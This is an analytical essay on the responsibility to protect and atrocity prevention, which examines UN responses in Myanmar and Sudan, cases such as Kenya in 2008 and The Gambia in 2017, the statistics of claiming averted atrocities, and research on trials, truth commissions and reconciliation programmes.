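After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, some protesters carried placards asking the world to apply the responsibility to protect. The UN Security Council left most of the diplomacy to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In April 2021 ASEAN's leaders agreed on a plan with the head of the junta, Min Aung Hlaing, that began with an immediate end to violence, but he ignored it. The Council did not pass a resolution on the crisis until December 2022. The resolution demanded an end to the violence but threatened no penalty, and China, Russia and India abstained.

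Bellamy and his interviewer at the Global Centre agreed in 2025 that the Council was still deferring to ASEAN, which did not want to do much. *Farewell the Responsibility to Protect?* (Gallagher, 2025) explains that ASEAN's members resist calling the violence in Myanmar an atrocity crime, though they do not reject the doctrine itself. The drafters in 2005 had assumed that governments would at least agree on whether one of the four crimes was taking place.

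Myanmar's ambassador to the UN, who opposes the army, told the General Assembly in July 2026 that more than 8,000 people had died and over 3.7 million had fled their homes since the coup, according to the UN's *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly*. He asked for a binding Security Council resolution. Myanmar has needed one since at least 2017, but China can still veto it.

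### Sudan

By the spring of 2024 the Rapid Support Forces had surrounded El Fasher, the last big city in Darfur under the Sudanese army's control. They had already shown what they might do if they captured it. In 2023 they and allied militias had killed thousands of people, mainly from the Masalit minority, in the city of El Geneina.

On 13 June 2024 the Council adopted Resolution 2736, which demanded that the Rapid Support Forces end the siege. Fourteen members voted for it and Russia abstained. The resolution set no deadline or penalty, and the siege continued for another sixteen months. During that time Raymond's research group at Yale University published satellite images of burned neighbourhoods and growing cemeteries. In 2025 the images also showed an earth wall that the besiegers were building around the city, which made it harder to escape or bring in food. About a quarter of a million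 civilians were still in the city when it fell on 26 October 2025.

Russia vetoed a British and Sierra Leonean draft resolution on protecting Sudan's civilians in November 2024, although all fourteen other members of the Security Council supported it. But the draft would not have sent troops. UN investigators had recommended a protection force that September, but Guterres told the Council a month later that the conditions for one did not exist, and no member proposed sending one to El Fasher. The veto therefore explains less of the failure to protect civilians in Sudan than in Syria. Governments could have put more pressure on the Rapid Support Forces' suppliers without a Council vote, and mostly chose not to.

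Bellamy argues that an active regional organisation can often persuade the Council to act if no permanent member has vital interests at stake. This explanation fits all four cases. The Arab League persuaded the Council to act over Libya. It was also active over Syria, but Russia had too much at stake. ASEAN did not ask for enforcement in Myanmar, nor did the African Union in Darfur. With only four cases, other explanations would also fit, such as how easily outsiders could bomb the attackers.

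### Has the doctrine changed what states do?

Bellamy thinks it has. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people without the Council putting the killing on its agenda, which he considers unthinkable today. In 1982 Assad's father sent the Syrian army to crush an uprising in Hama, where it killed at least 10,000 people, and the Council did not take it up. When Assad began his own crackdown in 2011, the Council was debating Syria within weeks. Bellamy adds that when a veto blocks the Council, governments now turn to other bodies, such as the General Assembly and the UN Human Rights Council.

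Hehir calls the responsibility to protect a "vacuous slogan". In his view, governments endorse it because they know they can then violate it without serious consequences.

Governments discuss atrocities more than they did during the Cold War, but the comparison doesn't show that the responsibility to protect is the reason. The Security Council was already debating Bosnia and Rwanda in the early 1990s, a decade before states adopted the doctrine. Bellamy himself thinks that whatever caused the earlier decline in atrocities also produced the doctrine.

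Gallagher uses a definition from the political scientists Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, under which a norm is dead when violating it has become the rule and nobody tries to use it as a reference point any more. The responsibility to protect is alive by that test. The General Assembly voted by 115 to 15 in 2021 to put it on the formal agenda, and Gallagher cites a study which found that about 65% of speakers who discussed it in the Security Council were positive about it. But this can't settle the dispute with Hehir, who also expects governments to praise the doctrine because doing so requires nothing of them.

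A better test is whether governments give up or risk more to stop atrocities than they used to. Researchers could compare atrocities of similar severity, in countries of similar strategic importance, before and after 2005. If Bellamy is right, governments should have cut off arms to a friendly regime, given up trade or risked their own soldiers more often in the later cases. If Hehir is right, governments' interests alone should predict what they did in both periods.

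Darfur allows a rough version of this comparison, because many of the attackers in the 2020s came from the same militias as those in the 2000s. Between 2004 and 2007 the Council imposed an arms embargo on Darfur, referred it to the ICC and approved a mission of up to 26,000 peacekeepers. During the siege of El Fasher it kept the embargo, sanctioned two of the besiegers' commanders and sent no troops. This is evidence that the norm has not grown steadily stronger, and is consistent with Bellamy's view that it grew and then weakened over the past twenty years. He recalls that the number of countries for which the Council's resolutions cited the doctrine rose from none to a peak of about nine, and has since fallen to about three. The number fell even though atrocities were increasing again.

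### After the twentieth anniversary

In June 2025, at the start of the General Assembly's anniversary debate, Guterres called the doctrine an "unfulfilled promise", according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *World failing to protect civilians from mass atrocity crimes*. Inter Press Service's *Does the UN Overstep Its Responsibility to Protect Mandate?* (2025) reports much harsher criticism from two permanent members of the Security Council: Russia called the doctrine a tool for Western interference, and the United States called it dangerous and destabilising and refused to subordinate its sovereignty to "shifting international norms".

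Gallagher had argued earlier that year that governments dispute how to apply the doctrine but nobody denies its validity. The American and Russian speeches weaken that claim. The United States still accepted that each state should protect its own people, but it rejected the idea that outsiders share the responsibility, which was the main thing the doctrine added to existing law. Michael Ignatieff, a member of the 2001 commission, now says that the doctrine belongs to a "vanished era". He has written that the commission assumed American-led coalitions would be ready to protect civilians abroad.

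Even sympathetic officials have begun to avoid the term. Gallagher found that the staff he spoke to at a British government unit for preventing mass atrocities either knew little about the doctrine or deliberately did not mention it. The usual explanation is that Libya discredited it. Gallagher suggests another reason, that the doctrine requires states to work through the UN, whereas Britain maintains that it may intervene for humanitarian reasons without the Security Council's approval. If he is right, the doctrine slightly restrains governments from intervening.

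The doctrine has had more effect on bureaucracies. Luxembourg told a UN General Assembly debate in July 2026 that more than 60 states had appointed an official to coordinate work on it, and that over a dozen had set up national bodies for preventing atrocities. Mexico and France are also trying to revive the commission's idea that the Security Council's permanent members should refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Their initiative has 118 supporters, but it is voluntary, and Russia, China and the United States have not joined.

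The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026) notes that very few states named a particular country in the debate. The main exception was Gaza, which twenty speakers, representing 68 states, raised mostly as an example of double standards. The delegate from Rwanda, whose government has backed the M23 rebels in eastern Congo, told the Assembly that the greatest problem was now a lack of early action rather than of early warning, and that political considerations too often shielded those responsible.

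## Atrocities said to have been averted

Supporters of the prevention regime object that Syria, Myanmar and Sudan are a biased sample, because failures of prevention become well known and averted massacres usually do not. They point to Macedonia, Burundi, Kenya and The Gambia, where a feared catastrophe did not happen or stopped early. The claim for Kenya in 2008 is fairly strong. In the other three countries outsiders achieved something useful, but it is doubtful that they prevented a mass killing.

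### How to test a claim

Most datasets record deaths, so they leave out the most successful interventions. The dataset used most often to study genocide, from the US-funded Political Instability Task Force, includes a case only if the violence lasted more than six months and killed a substantial part of the targeted group. Butcher and colleagues point out that this excludes attempts that peacekeepers or other outsiders may have stopped early, such as Ivory Coast in 2011. Forecasts based on such data may underestimate the risk, because a country where outsiders stopped a genocide in its second week looks the same as one that was never in danger.

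The Targeted Mass Killing dataset is meant to include failed and prevented attempts, but its threshold of 25 deaths excludes cases in which an intervention worked before that many people had died. Not all the attempts it includes are successes for prevention, since some perpetrators stop because they are too weak to go on or already have what they wanted.

Credit for a non-event is also easy to claim. A mediator whose talks end in calm will say that he prevented a bloodbath, and nobody can prove him wrong. Five kinds of evidence help to check him:

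- Prior risk. How often do countries in this position suffer a mass killing when nobody intervenes?
- Signs of preparation, such as lists of victims, new militias, deliveries of weapons or broadcasts calling for murder.
- Timing. The danger should recede after the intervention and not before it, and preferably within days.
- The would-be perpetrators' own accounts. Orders and messages from the time are worth more than later interviews, because few people admit that they were about to commit a massacre.
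- Comparison with similar places that outsiders left alone.

### What a quiet year proves

Statistical forecasts give a rough estimate of prior risk. The Early Warning Project fits a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, to data on mass killings since 1960. It starts with more than 30 facts about each country, such as its population, recent coups and limits on free speech, and drops those that do not help predict new mass killings. In tests on later years, about two thirds of the countries that went on to have a new mass killing were among the 30 the model ranked highest. Only about two countries have a new mass killing in a typical year, so 28 or 29 of those 30 do not. A government that sent envoys to all 30 could therefore claim more than two dozen successes a year even if the envoys had no effect.

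The Wire reports, for example, that the project put India's risk of a new mass killing in 2025 or 2026 at 7.5%, the fourth highest among 168 countries and the highest of any without a mass killing already under way. DT Next's *The red flags all around us* instead puts Chad ahead of India among countries without one. The Wire gives the project's estimate for 2022–23 as 7.4%.

Bayes' rule shows how much someone should learn from a quiet period after an intervention:

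odds that it worked, afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of quiet if it works ÷ chance of quiet if it does not)

Suppose outsiders send mediators to a country with a 7.5% risk of mass killing over the next two years, and an observer thinks it equally likely that they will halve the risk and that they will make no difference. The chance of two quiet years is 96.25% if they halve the risk and 92.5% if they make no difference. The first figure is only 1.04 times the second, so two quiet years should raise the observer's confidence that the mediators halved the risk from 50% to 51%. If the two possibilities were instead that they remove the risk entirely and that they make no difference, confidence that they removed it would rise only to 52%. Ten quiet years, or five such periods in a row, would raise confidence that they halve the risk to about 55%.

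The same calculation gives a very different answer when the danger is acute. Suppose militias have surrounded a town and drawn up lists of people to kill, and the risk is 80%. Halving it would raise the chance of quiet from 20% to 60%, a ratio of 3, so a quiet outcome should raise the observer's confidence from 50% to 75%. No national forecast comes near 80%, and for 2024–25 the project put only four countries above 10%. A strong claim that an atrocity was averted therefore needs evidence of immediate preparation, which a model based on yearly data cannot provide.

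Pooling cases makes it easier to tell whether interventions work, but it takes many cases. If outsiders intervened 100 times in countries with a 7.5% risk of mass killing, we would expect seven or eight mass killings if the interventions had no effect, and about four if they halved the risk. But even with no effect, three or fewer would occur about 5% of the time by chance, so 100 interventions might not be enough to show whether they worked.

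These forecasts also do not measure the risk without prevention. The model is based on data from a period in which outsiders sometimes intervened, so if they often succeeded, the risk without intervention is higher than 7.5%. The project warns that its model is not causal and cannot be used to evaluate policies.

### Macedonia, 1992–99

Macedonia left Yugoslavia without a war in 1991, and the Yugoslav army withdrew the following spring. President Kiro Gligorov feared that the fighting further north would spread and asked the UN for troops. In December 1992 the Security Council approved the first UN force sent to prevent a war from starting. About 1,000 soldiers, mostly from the Nordic countries and the United States, watched the borders with Serbia and Albania. Meanwhile, diplomats worked to improve relations between the government and the large Albanian minority. When Serbian soldiers occupied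 a hill on the disputed border in 1994, the UN commander negotiated their withdrawal.

No war broke out while the force was there, but the evidence that it prevented one is thin. Greek officials later said that Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, had suggested dividing Macedonia between Serbia and Greece, but nobody has produced a Serbian plan to invade, let alone to commit a massacre. The best rival explanation is that Serbia had little reason to attack. Its forces were busy elsewhere, and Serbs made up about 2% of Macedonia's population, compared with nearly a third of Bosnia's. A thousand lightly armed soldiers could not have stopped the Yugoslav army, although the Americans among them would have made an attack much riskier.

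The force's departure offers a partial test of its effect. China vetoed its renewal in February 1999, shortly after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan. Within weeks NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, and more than 300,000 Kosovo Albanians fled to Macedonia. The country held together, though it still had some outside protection from NATO troops stationed there. In 2001 Albanian rebels, some of them based in Kosovo, began an insurgency that killed perhaps 200 people before European and American mediators arranged a settlement. UN soldiers on the border might have made the insurgency harder to start. So the force may have delayed a small war, but there is little sign that a mass killing was coming. It was still a sensible precaution, because it cost little and a war like Bosnia's would have been a disaster.

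### Burundi from 1993

In October 1993 soldiers from Burundi's Tutsi minority murdered Melchior Ndadaye, the country's first Hutu president. Hutu civilians then killed Tutsi neighbours, the Tutsi-led army killed Hutu in reprisal, and tens of thousands of people died. The UN sent the Mauritanian diplomat Ahmedou Ould-Abdallah, who spent two years mediating between the parties. In April 1994 Ndadaye's successor and Rwanda's president died in the same plane crash. Genocide began in Rwanda within hours, but in Burundi Ould-Abdallah helped bring political and military leaders together to appeal for calm, and no killing on that scale followed.

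Rwanda and Burundi had the same ethnic groups and lost their presidents in the same crash, but they differed in who controlled the army. The people who organised Rwanda's genocide controlled an army and militias, and had prepared for months. In Burundi the threatened minority controlled the army, so Hutu extremists had no means of doing the same. This is the best rival explanation for why Burundi avoided a similar genocide, but it does not account for the risk that the army itself would carry out mass killings, as it had in 1972, when it killed 100,000 or more Hutu.

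Burundi's civil war had killed around 300,000 people by 2005, which counts against the wider claim that mediation saved the country. Two former presidents, Tanzania's Julius Nyerere and then South Africa's Nelson Mandela, led talks that produced a power-sharing agreement in 2000. The main rebel groups did not sign it, and the largest fought on until 2003. African and later UN peacekeepers then helped carry out the settlement. Mediators probably shortened the war, but they spent most of those years negotiating while the killing continued.

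Burundi also shows that a feared genocide can fail to occur even when nobody intervenes. In 2015 President Pierre Nkurunziza sought a third term, security forces killed protesters and opponents, and officials and campaigners abroad warned of another genocide. That December the African Union approved a force of 5,000 soldiers, but it backed down when Burundi refused to admit them. Hundreds of people died, but no genocide followed. If the troops had gone in, their supporters would probably now count Burundi in 2015 among the genocides averted. Mandela's agreement may deserve some credit instead, because it led to an army that was half Hutu and half Tutsi, which was hard to turn against either group.

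### Kenya in 2008

Violence over Kenya's election had already killed hundreds of people when the former UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan reached Nairobi on 22 January 2008. The African Union had asked him to mediate between President Mwai Kibaki and his rival, Raila Odinga. Annan insisted on a single set of talks so that neither man could seek a friendlier mediator. The United States and European governments threatened to withhold visas and aid from anyone who obstructed him. On 28 February, Kibaki and Odinga agreed to share power, with Odinga as prime minister.

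This claim does better on most of the tests. The danger clearly existed, since more than 1,000 people died. A Kenyan commission of inquiry later found that politicians and businessmen had organised some of the attacks, and armed groups on both sides were still mobilising during the talks. The timing also fits fairly well. Attacks in Nakuru and Naivasha killed many people just after Annan arrived, but the violence subsided in February, after the two sides signed a first agreement to end it. An earlier attempt at mediation by Ghana's president had failed within days, which suggests that the rivals were not about to settle on their own.

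Politicians had organised similar ethnic attacks in Kenya's Rift Valley around the 1992 election. No outside mediator stepped in, and the attacks continued on and off for more than two years and killed about 1,500 people. The comparison is imperfect because the ruling party was behind most of that violence and had less reason to bargain.

The best rival explanation is that the leaders used violence to win a share of power and would have stopped it once they had one, whoever hosted the talks. The attackers had also driven hundreds of thousands of people out of mixed areas, so fewer targets remained. The Global Observatory's *Everyone Supports Preventing Atrocity Crimes, But What Works?* (2018) concludes that most mass atrocities end because of internal dynamics, so outsiders do best when they try to change local political calculations. Annan did roughly that by giving two men who wanted power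 a way to share it, while foreign governments made it harder for them to refuse. Local politics and mediation are therefore not competing explanations here. Annan probably prevented many further deaths, though nobody can say whether hundreds or tens of thousands.

Kenya's calm 2013 election is weaker evidence that his mediation worked. The talks had put constitutional reform on the agenda, and Kenya completed it in 2010, but the alliance that Kenyatta and Ruto formed against the ICC could have kept the election peaceful without that reform.

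### The Gambia in 2017

Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled The Gambia since a coup in 1994, lost the election of December 2016, conceded, then rejected the result a week later. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) sent several presidents to persuade him to leave and assembled about 7,000 troops, led by Senegal. On 19 January 2017 the winner, Adama Barrow, took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal. The UN Security Council endorsed the regional effort the same day, without expressly authorising force, and troops crossed the border. They then paused so that the presidents of Guinea and Mauritania could try one last time to persuade Jammeh to leave. He flew into exile on 21 January, with assurances about his safety and property.

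Outside pressure almost certainly removed Jammeh. He had refused to go for six weeks and left within two days of the troops' arrival. His army chief had said that his soldiers would not fight them. It is unclear whether Jammeh's removal prevented an atrocity. There is no good evidence that he was preparing a massacre, although in 2016 he had publicly threatened to kill members of the Mandinka, the country's largest ethnic group, and some 45,000 people fled to Senegal during the crisis. A truth commission later held his government responsible for about 240 killings over 22 years. The victims were opponents and suspects rather than whole communities. The most plausible alternative to a massacre is therefore that, without the troops, he would have held on through arrests and a few more murders, or fallen to his own army.

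Ivory Coast shows why West African governments were worried. Laurent Gbagbo refused to accept that he had lost the 2010 presidential election. ECOWAS threatened force but sent no troops, and about 3,000 people died before rebels captured him in April 2011, with help from French and UN forces. The risk was never as high in The Gambia, which had one small army and is almost surrounded by Senegal, whereas Ivory Coast had two rival armies left over from a civil war.

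The exit mattered as much as the troops. No international court had charged Jammeh, so a comfortable exile was still open to him.

### What research has found about each tool

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum has reviewed research on 12 tools that outsiders use against atrocities. Its summaries include *Mediation*, *Peace Operations*, *Prosecutions*, *Targeted sanctions* and *Naming and shaming*, which means publicising abuses and who committed them. For every tool, some studies found that it worked and others did not. The museum then looked at what the successful uses had in common.

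| Tool | Reports reviewed | Reports on mass atrocities themselves | Evidence on what makes it work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 138 | 7 | Relatively strong: a committed, unbiased mediator with leverage and no competing mediators |
| Peace operations | 129 | 9 | Relatively strong: many troops, early arrival, the host government's consent |
| Prosecutions | 70 | 41 | Relatively strong: government cooperation, no war under way, convictions or severe punishment |
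| Economic sanctions on a whole country | 29 | 3 | Limited |
| Naming and shaming | 23 | 2 | Limited |
| Sanctions on particular people or firms | 19 | 5 | Limited |
| Arms embargoes | 14 | 0 | Relatively strong on one point: embargoes do better alongside other tools |

The figures for arms embargoes and for sanctions on whole countries come from an older summary by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. Most reports study related outcomes, such as human rights abuses or the return of civil war, rather than atrocities themselves. *What Does Recent Research Say about the Effectiveness of Atrocity Prevention*, an update that added about 80 studies from 2021 and 2022, found that this was still true of the large majority.

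The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's evidence ratings are less demanding than they sound. Its *Methodology Overview* (2024) explains that reviewers added up scores for individual studies. A study scores 1 if it links a factor, such as a larger force, to success against mass atrocities, and 0.5 if it links the factor to a related outcome. Contrary findings subtract the same amounts, and null or mixed findings pull the total towards zero. A total above 3 counts as "stronger" evidence. Seven favourable studies of civil war, a related outcome, would score 3.5 and qualify even if nobody had studied mass atrocities. The finding on arms embargoes rests entirely on such indirect evidence, because the museum found no eligible study of their effect on atrocities.

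The votes are also not weighted by how well a study dealt with selection effects, so a careful study of peacekeeping that uses the rotation of Security Council seats counts no more than a simple comparison of countries with and without peacekeepers. Several studies may use the same death counts, in which case their votes are not independent. The reviewers knew that specialists advise against counting votes, but the studies differed too much to combine in a better way.

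Across several tools, success was associated with strong commitment, international coordination, the use of more than one tool at a time and impartial treatment of all sides. The update added cooperation from the country concerned to this list. Kenya and The Gambia fit the pattern, since a united region backed the effort and combined talks with threats. But commitment is easier to see in an effort that worked, and outsiders may coordinate well because the problem is easy. A government that consents to peacekeepers or prosecutions may already have decided against mass killing.

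In the *Foreword* to the review, the museum warns against treating a lack of clear evidence as evidence that a tool fails. That is fair for targeted sanctions, which have only five direct studies, but less reassuring for prosecutions, where 41 reports on mass atrocities still gave no consistent answer. The review also leaves out some of the largest questions about the prevention regime, including the effects of creating the ICC and of promoting norms against atrocities. It excludes military intervention because most of the statistical studies mixed up combat with peacekeeping or with arming one side.

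*Assessing the Anti-Atrocity Toolbox*, a separate review from the World Peace Foundation, also notes that research on anti-atrocity tools overwhelmingly measures killing and seldom counts expulsion, rape or disappearances. Counting only killings makes Kenya's settlement look better than it did to the hundreds of thousands of people who had lost their homes.

Solomon notes with surprise in *Distilling the Atrocity Prevention Literature* that little research separates atrocities by governments from those by armed groups. According to the review, committed mediators with leverage tend to do better. Because of the gap in research, it does not establish whether that holds when the government they must persuade is doing the killing.

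## Trials, truth commissions and whether violence returns

Countries that have suffered a mass killing are more likely than others to suffer another. Many have tried to lower that risk by putting perpetrators on trial, setting up truth commissions (official inquiries that take testimony but cannot punish) or granting amnesties. Those that held trials have since been somewhat less repressive and less likely to return to civil war. But they may have been safer to begin with, and nobody has shown that trials prevent mass killing.

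### Why past killing predicts more

In a 2003 article, the political scientist Barbara Harff studied 126 civil wars and government collapses between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or the mass killing of political opponents. The risk was more than three times as high in countries that had already experienced such a killing. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2019-2020* puts the average risk of a new mass killing at just over 1% per country per year. If Harff's ratio applied to that average, a country with such a past would face a risk of roughly 3% a year, or about 46% over twenty years.

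A mass killing may itself raise the risk of another, because the killers may still command the police and have learned that massacres work, and survivors may want revenge. Trials could plausibly change that. But the earlier killing may also result from a lasting condition, such as a government that excludes part of the population. The Political Instability Task Force (PITF 2016) found that very few mass killings happen outside the countries its models rate as high-risk, and that those countries tend to stay at high risk for long periods. Lasting conditions therefore probably explain much of the link between past and later killings, and a court can do little about them.

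### What happened in countries that held trials

*Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecution for Transitional Countries* (Kim and Sikkink 2009), a draft of a study published the next year, examines 100 countries that had become more democratic, emerged from civil war or gained independence. State agents from 48 of these countries had been prosecuted for human rights abuses, mostly in domestic courts. The paper scores repression from 0 to 8 by adding scores for torture, summary execution, disappearances and political imprisonment. It controls for factors including war, democracy, wealth and population.

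Countries that had prosecuted anyone scored 0.16 points lower at first and about 0.32 points lower after five years. The difference grows because repression is habitual. Kim and Sikkink's figures imply that about 56% of any change carries over into the following year. For a country with 20 years of prosecutions, the most possible in their data, the initial difference is 0.34 points and the long-run difference is

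0.34 × (1 + 0.564 + 0.564² + …) = 0.34 ÷ (1 − 0.564) ≈ 0.78 points

Truth commissions also seemed to help, by about 0.43 points in the long run. Kim and Sikkink infer that condemnation matters as well as fear of punishment, because truth commissions punish nobody. But governments that set them up may already have decided to behave better.

These are modest differences on an eight-point scale, and the scale is a poor measure of mass killing. In the underlying data, a government gets the worst mark for political killings once it commits about fifty in a year, so a regime that kills 60 people gets the same mark as one that kills 60,000.

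Olsen, Payne and Reiter (2010) reached a different conclusion in *The Justice Balance*, using their own database of 854 trials, truth commissions, amnesties and other measures (the count is from USIP, the US institute that published the book). They found that human rights and democracy improved where countries combined trials with amnesties, with or without a truth commission. Truth commissions alone did not help. They argued that trials hold some abusers to account while amnesties appease others who could bring down the new government.

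The rival teams, including Sikkink, Olsen, Payne and Reiter, later worked together on *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019), which studied 111 transitions to democracy in 89 countries between 1970 and 2010. On a similar eight-point scale, ten prosecutions were associated with an improvement of about 0.3 points and ten guilty verdicts with about 0.6. For comparison, a civil war made the score about 1.4 points worse. Amnesties made no clear difference to torture or killing, but countries that passed them placed slightly fewer restrictions on speech, elections and political organisation.

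The joint study did not support the idea that trials and amnesties work best together. Its estimates imply that each amnesty reduced the benefit of a trial by about a sixth. However, according to the project's grant record on Grantome, trials improved human rights alongside partial amnesties, which do not cover war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. The older finding may therefore hold for partial amnesties.

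Dancy and colleagues also tested Snyder and Vinjamuri's 2003 warning that trials could provoke the accused into committing more atrocities. One-sided violence was no higher in the year after new prosecutions, and there was weak evidence that it was slightly lower. In countries that had a civil war after their transition, amnesties rather than trials were associated with less killing, but that evidence was also weak and came from only 23 transitions. This is the most relevant test for preventing atrocities, and it gives little support to either trials or amnesties.

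### Trials and renewed civil war

Most mass killing happens during civil wars, so preventing another war would remove its usual setting. Esala and Peters (2026), in *Accountability for Atrocities Evidence Brief #1*, reviewed 16 studies of how justice measures affect whether wars end and whether they return. Amnesties granted during the fighting did not make it more likely to end. Amnesties granted afterwards were associated with a lower risk of renewed war only if they excluded serious crimes. Loyle and Appel (2017) found that the benefit of amnesties grew over time.

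The newest data come from the Transitional Justice Evaluation Tools project, which Dancy and Sikkink help to run. Its *New trends in transitional justice*, published by Open Global Rights, covers 99 countries affected by civil war. The team found that ten trials were associated with a roughly 25% lower chance that war would resume after ten years of peace. Reparations seemed to help slightly, while amnesties and truth commissions made no difference. Trials were also associated with more political polarisation and tighter restrictions on civil society organisations.

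The effect of trials may depend heavily on who is tried. In the World Bank's *Transitional justice, the rule of law, and conflict recurrence*, Payne, Reiter and three colleagues report that conflict returned about 70% less often where courts tried low- and mid-ranking offenders, but about 65% more often where they tried high-ranking ones. If the two effects multiply, a country that tried both groups would have about half as much renewed conflict as one that tried nobody. Payne and colleagues suggest that a leader's followers may see his trial as an attack on their whole group. But the risk of conflict may also have been higher before the trial, because a government is more likely to try an enemy leader while he still has followers who could fight.

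This result raises doubts about the prevention regime's focus on leaders, which rests on the fact that they organise most atrocities. The study looked only three and five years ahead, so it would miss any benefit that took a generation to appear. Kim and Sikkink expect most of the deterrence to come that slowly, as new officers and politicians learn what happened to their predecessors.

### Safer countries can afford justice

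A government that wants to try its former torturers needs competent judges, police who will arrest old colleagues, and some confidence that the accused will not overthrow it. Rich, peaceful countries are more likely to have all of these, and they are also less likely to return to war whether or not they hold trials.

Trials can appear to prevent war even when they have no effect, if stable countries are more likely to hold them. Suppose 100 countries have just come out of civil war. Half are stable, with a 10% chance of renewed war, and half are fragile, with a 50% chance. Trials don't change either risk, but 40 of the stable countries hold them and only 10 of the fragile ones do. On average, war returns in 9 of the 50 countries with trials and 21 of the 50 without. A researcher who could not tell the stable countries from the fragile ones would conclude that trials had cut the risk by more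 than half.

Controlling for income and democracy removes some of this distortion, but no dataset records how much a president privately fears his generals. According to *In Law and War* (Binningsbø, Loyle and Drange, 2023), what governments do about justice during a war often shapes what they do about it afterwards. The choice to hold trials may therefore partly reflect how the war was fought.

The bias can also run the other way, since worse abuses create more demand for trials. To address both problems, Dancy and colleagues compare each country with its own record over time, and give more weight to comparisons between countries with similar courts, past abuses and transitions. They calculate that unmeasured differences would have to influence whether a country holds trials several times as strongly as the measured ones do to explain away the result. This is reassuring if the measured differences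 include most of what matters.

Studies of countries after a transition also leave out the dictators who never step down. In *Another Follow-Up to Sikkink*, Escriba-Folch and Wright (2011) predicted that trials in neighbouring countries would make dictators cling to power. Their full test, published in 2015, found this effect for dictators who rule through personal loyalty, but not for other authoritarian regimes, whose members can more easily keep some influence after a change of government. Trials may therefore protect people in countries that have already removed a dictator, but prolong the rule of dictators in neighbouring countries.

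### Village ceremonies and a radio drama

A few researchers have avoided the problem of selection by using a lottery to decide which communities take part in a reconciliation programme.

Sierra Leone's civil war killed more than 50,000 people between 1991 and 2002, and much of the violence was between neighbours. The national truth commission reached few villages, so a local organisation called Fambul Tok ("family talk") began holding its own ceremonies. After months of preparation, people gathered around a bonfire, where victims described what had happened to them and perpetrators asked for forgiveness. Nobody was punished or given money.

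Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2015), in *Can the Wounds of War be Healed*, paired similar clusters of up to ten villages and randomly chose one of each pair for a ceremony. They then surveyed people in 200 villages, some of them 31 months later. The final results appeared in 2016. J-PAL's *Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone*, a summary from a research network that specialises in randomised trials, gives these effects:

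| Outcome | Compared with places that had no ceremony |
|---|---|
| Trust in former fighters | 22% higher |
| Strength of social networks | 11% higher |
| Participation in parent–teacher associations | 32% higher |
| Signs of post-traumatic stress disorder | 11% of people instead of 8% |
| Depression | 47% more common |
| Anxiety | 37% more common |

The ceremonies brought communities closer but worsened many people's mental health, although supporters of truth-telling often assume that it heals individuals and communities together. The ceremonies also made no significant difference to whether people expected themselves or their neighbours to fight in a future rebellion, which was the study's closest measure of the risk of violence.

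*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) tested a radio soap opera in Rwanda, where broadcasters had incited the genocide ten years before. *New Dawn* followed two fictional communities through rising tension, an attack and its aftermath. Some characters made friends in the other community and spoke out against leaders who wanted violence. Paluck recruited 480 people in twelve Rwandan communities. For a year, participants in half the communities gathered every month to listen to *New Dawn*, while those in the other half gathered to listen to a soap opera about health.

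*New Dawn* hardly changed what people believed about the causes of violence, but it changed their sense of how Rwandans behave and ought to behave. If a listener would otherwise have had a 50% chance of telling his children to marry within their own group, hearing the program lowered it to about 40%. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree. At the end of the year, Paluck's team gave each community a stereo to share and watched the discussion. The *New Dawn* groups were more willing to question the first suggestion and to manage the stereo together.

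Kim and Sikkink argue that trials work partly by communicating norms. Paluck's experiment fits that idea, although it did not involve courts, because behaviour changed along with perceived norms while beliefs stayed almost the same. If norms can shift this easily, a hostile broadcaster might undo the change. With only six communities in each group, one or two unusual ones could account for some of the differences.

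Neither experiment measured violence. Both countries had been at peace for years, so there were no attacks to prevent. Friendlier neighbours also may not be able to stop an army. Mass killings are so rare that a larger experiment would not solve the problem. Even if someone could randomly assign trials to 50 of 100 high-risk countries, ten years of results might not show whether trials had halved the risk.

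### Rwanda

Rwanda has tried more people for genocide than any other country. The 1994 genocide killed 800,000 people, according to *Promoting justice and accountability in Africa* (2026), a paper from the South African research centre CSVR. The killing ended when the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), the mainly Tutsi rebel army, won the war. By 1998 about 130,000 suspects were in prison, and Rwanda's ordinary courts had tried about 1,300 people in two years. At that rate the trials would have taken well over a century. The international tribunal for Rwanda took on only a few dozen leading suspects.

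The government therefore adapted gacaca, a traditional way of settling village disputes. Locally elected judges without legal training ran about 12,000 community courts, which began work in pilot areas in 2002 and across the country in 2005. Before closing in 2012, the courts heard nearly two million cases against about a million people. About two thirds of the cases concerned looted or damaged property. People who confessed received shorter sentences, which many served partly through community work, and some families finally learned where their relatives' bodies were.

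The trials were often unfair. Defendants had no lawyers, and Human Rights Watch documented false accusations, intimidated witnesses and corrupt judges. The courts also could not try RPF soldiers for their crimes. A consultant to the UN refugee agency had estimated that the RPF killed between 25,000 and 45,000 civilians in 1994.

Rwanda has not had another genocide, but the timing suggests that gacaca was not the main reason. The last large-scale killing inside the country took place in 1997 and 1998, when Hutu insurgents and the army both killed civilians in the north-west. That killing ended several years before most gacaca courts opened.

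Military victory and tight political control explain the calm better. The organisers of the genocide lost their army and fled, and the RPF has governed ever since. Paul Kagame, president since 2000, officially won 99% of the vote in 2024. His government has used laws against "divisionism" and "genocide ideology" to jail critics, and several exiled opponents have been murdered. Paluck notes that Rwandans could not openly discuss ethnicity or question the official history, which is why *New Dawn* never mentioned Hutu or Tutsi. These rules make it hard to tell whether people have reconciled or are just keeping quiet. Harff found a higher risk of genocide where the ruling elite came mainly from an ethnic minority, as Rwanda's does, so the danger may return if the RPF loses control.

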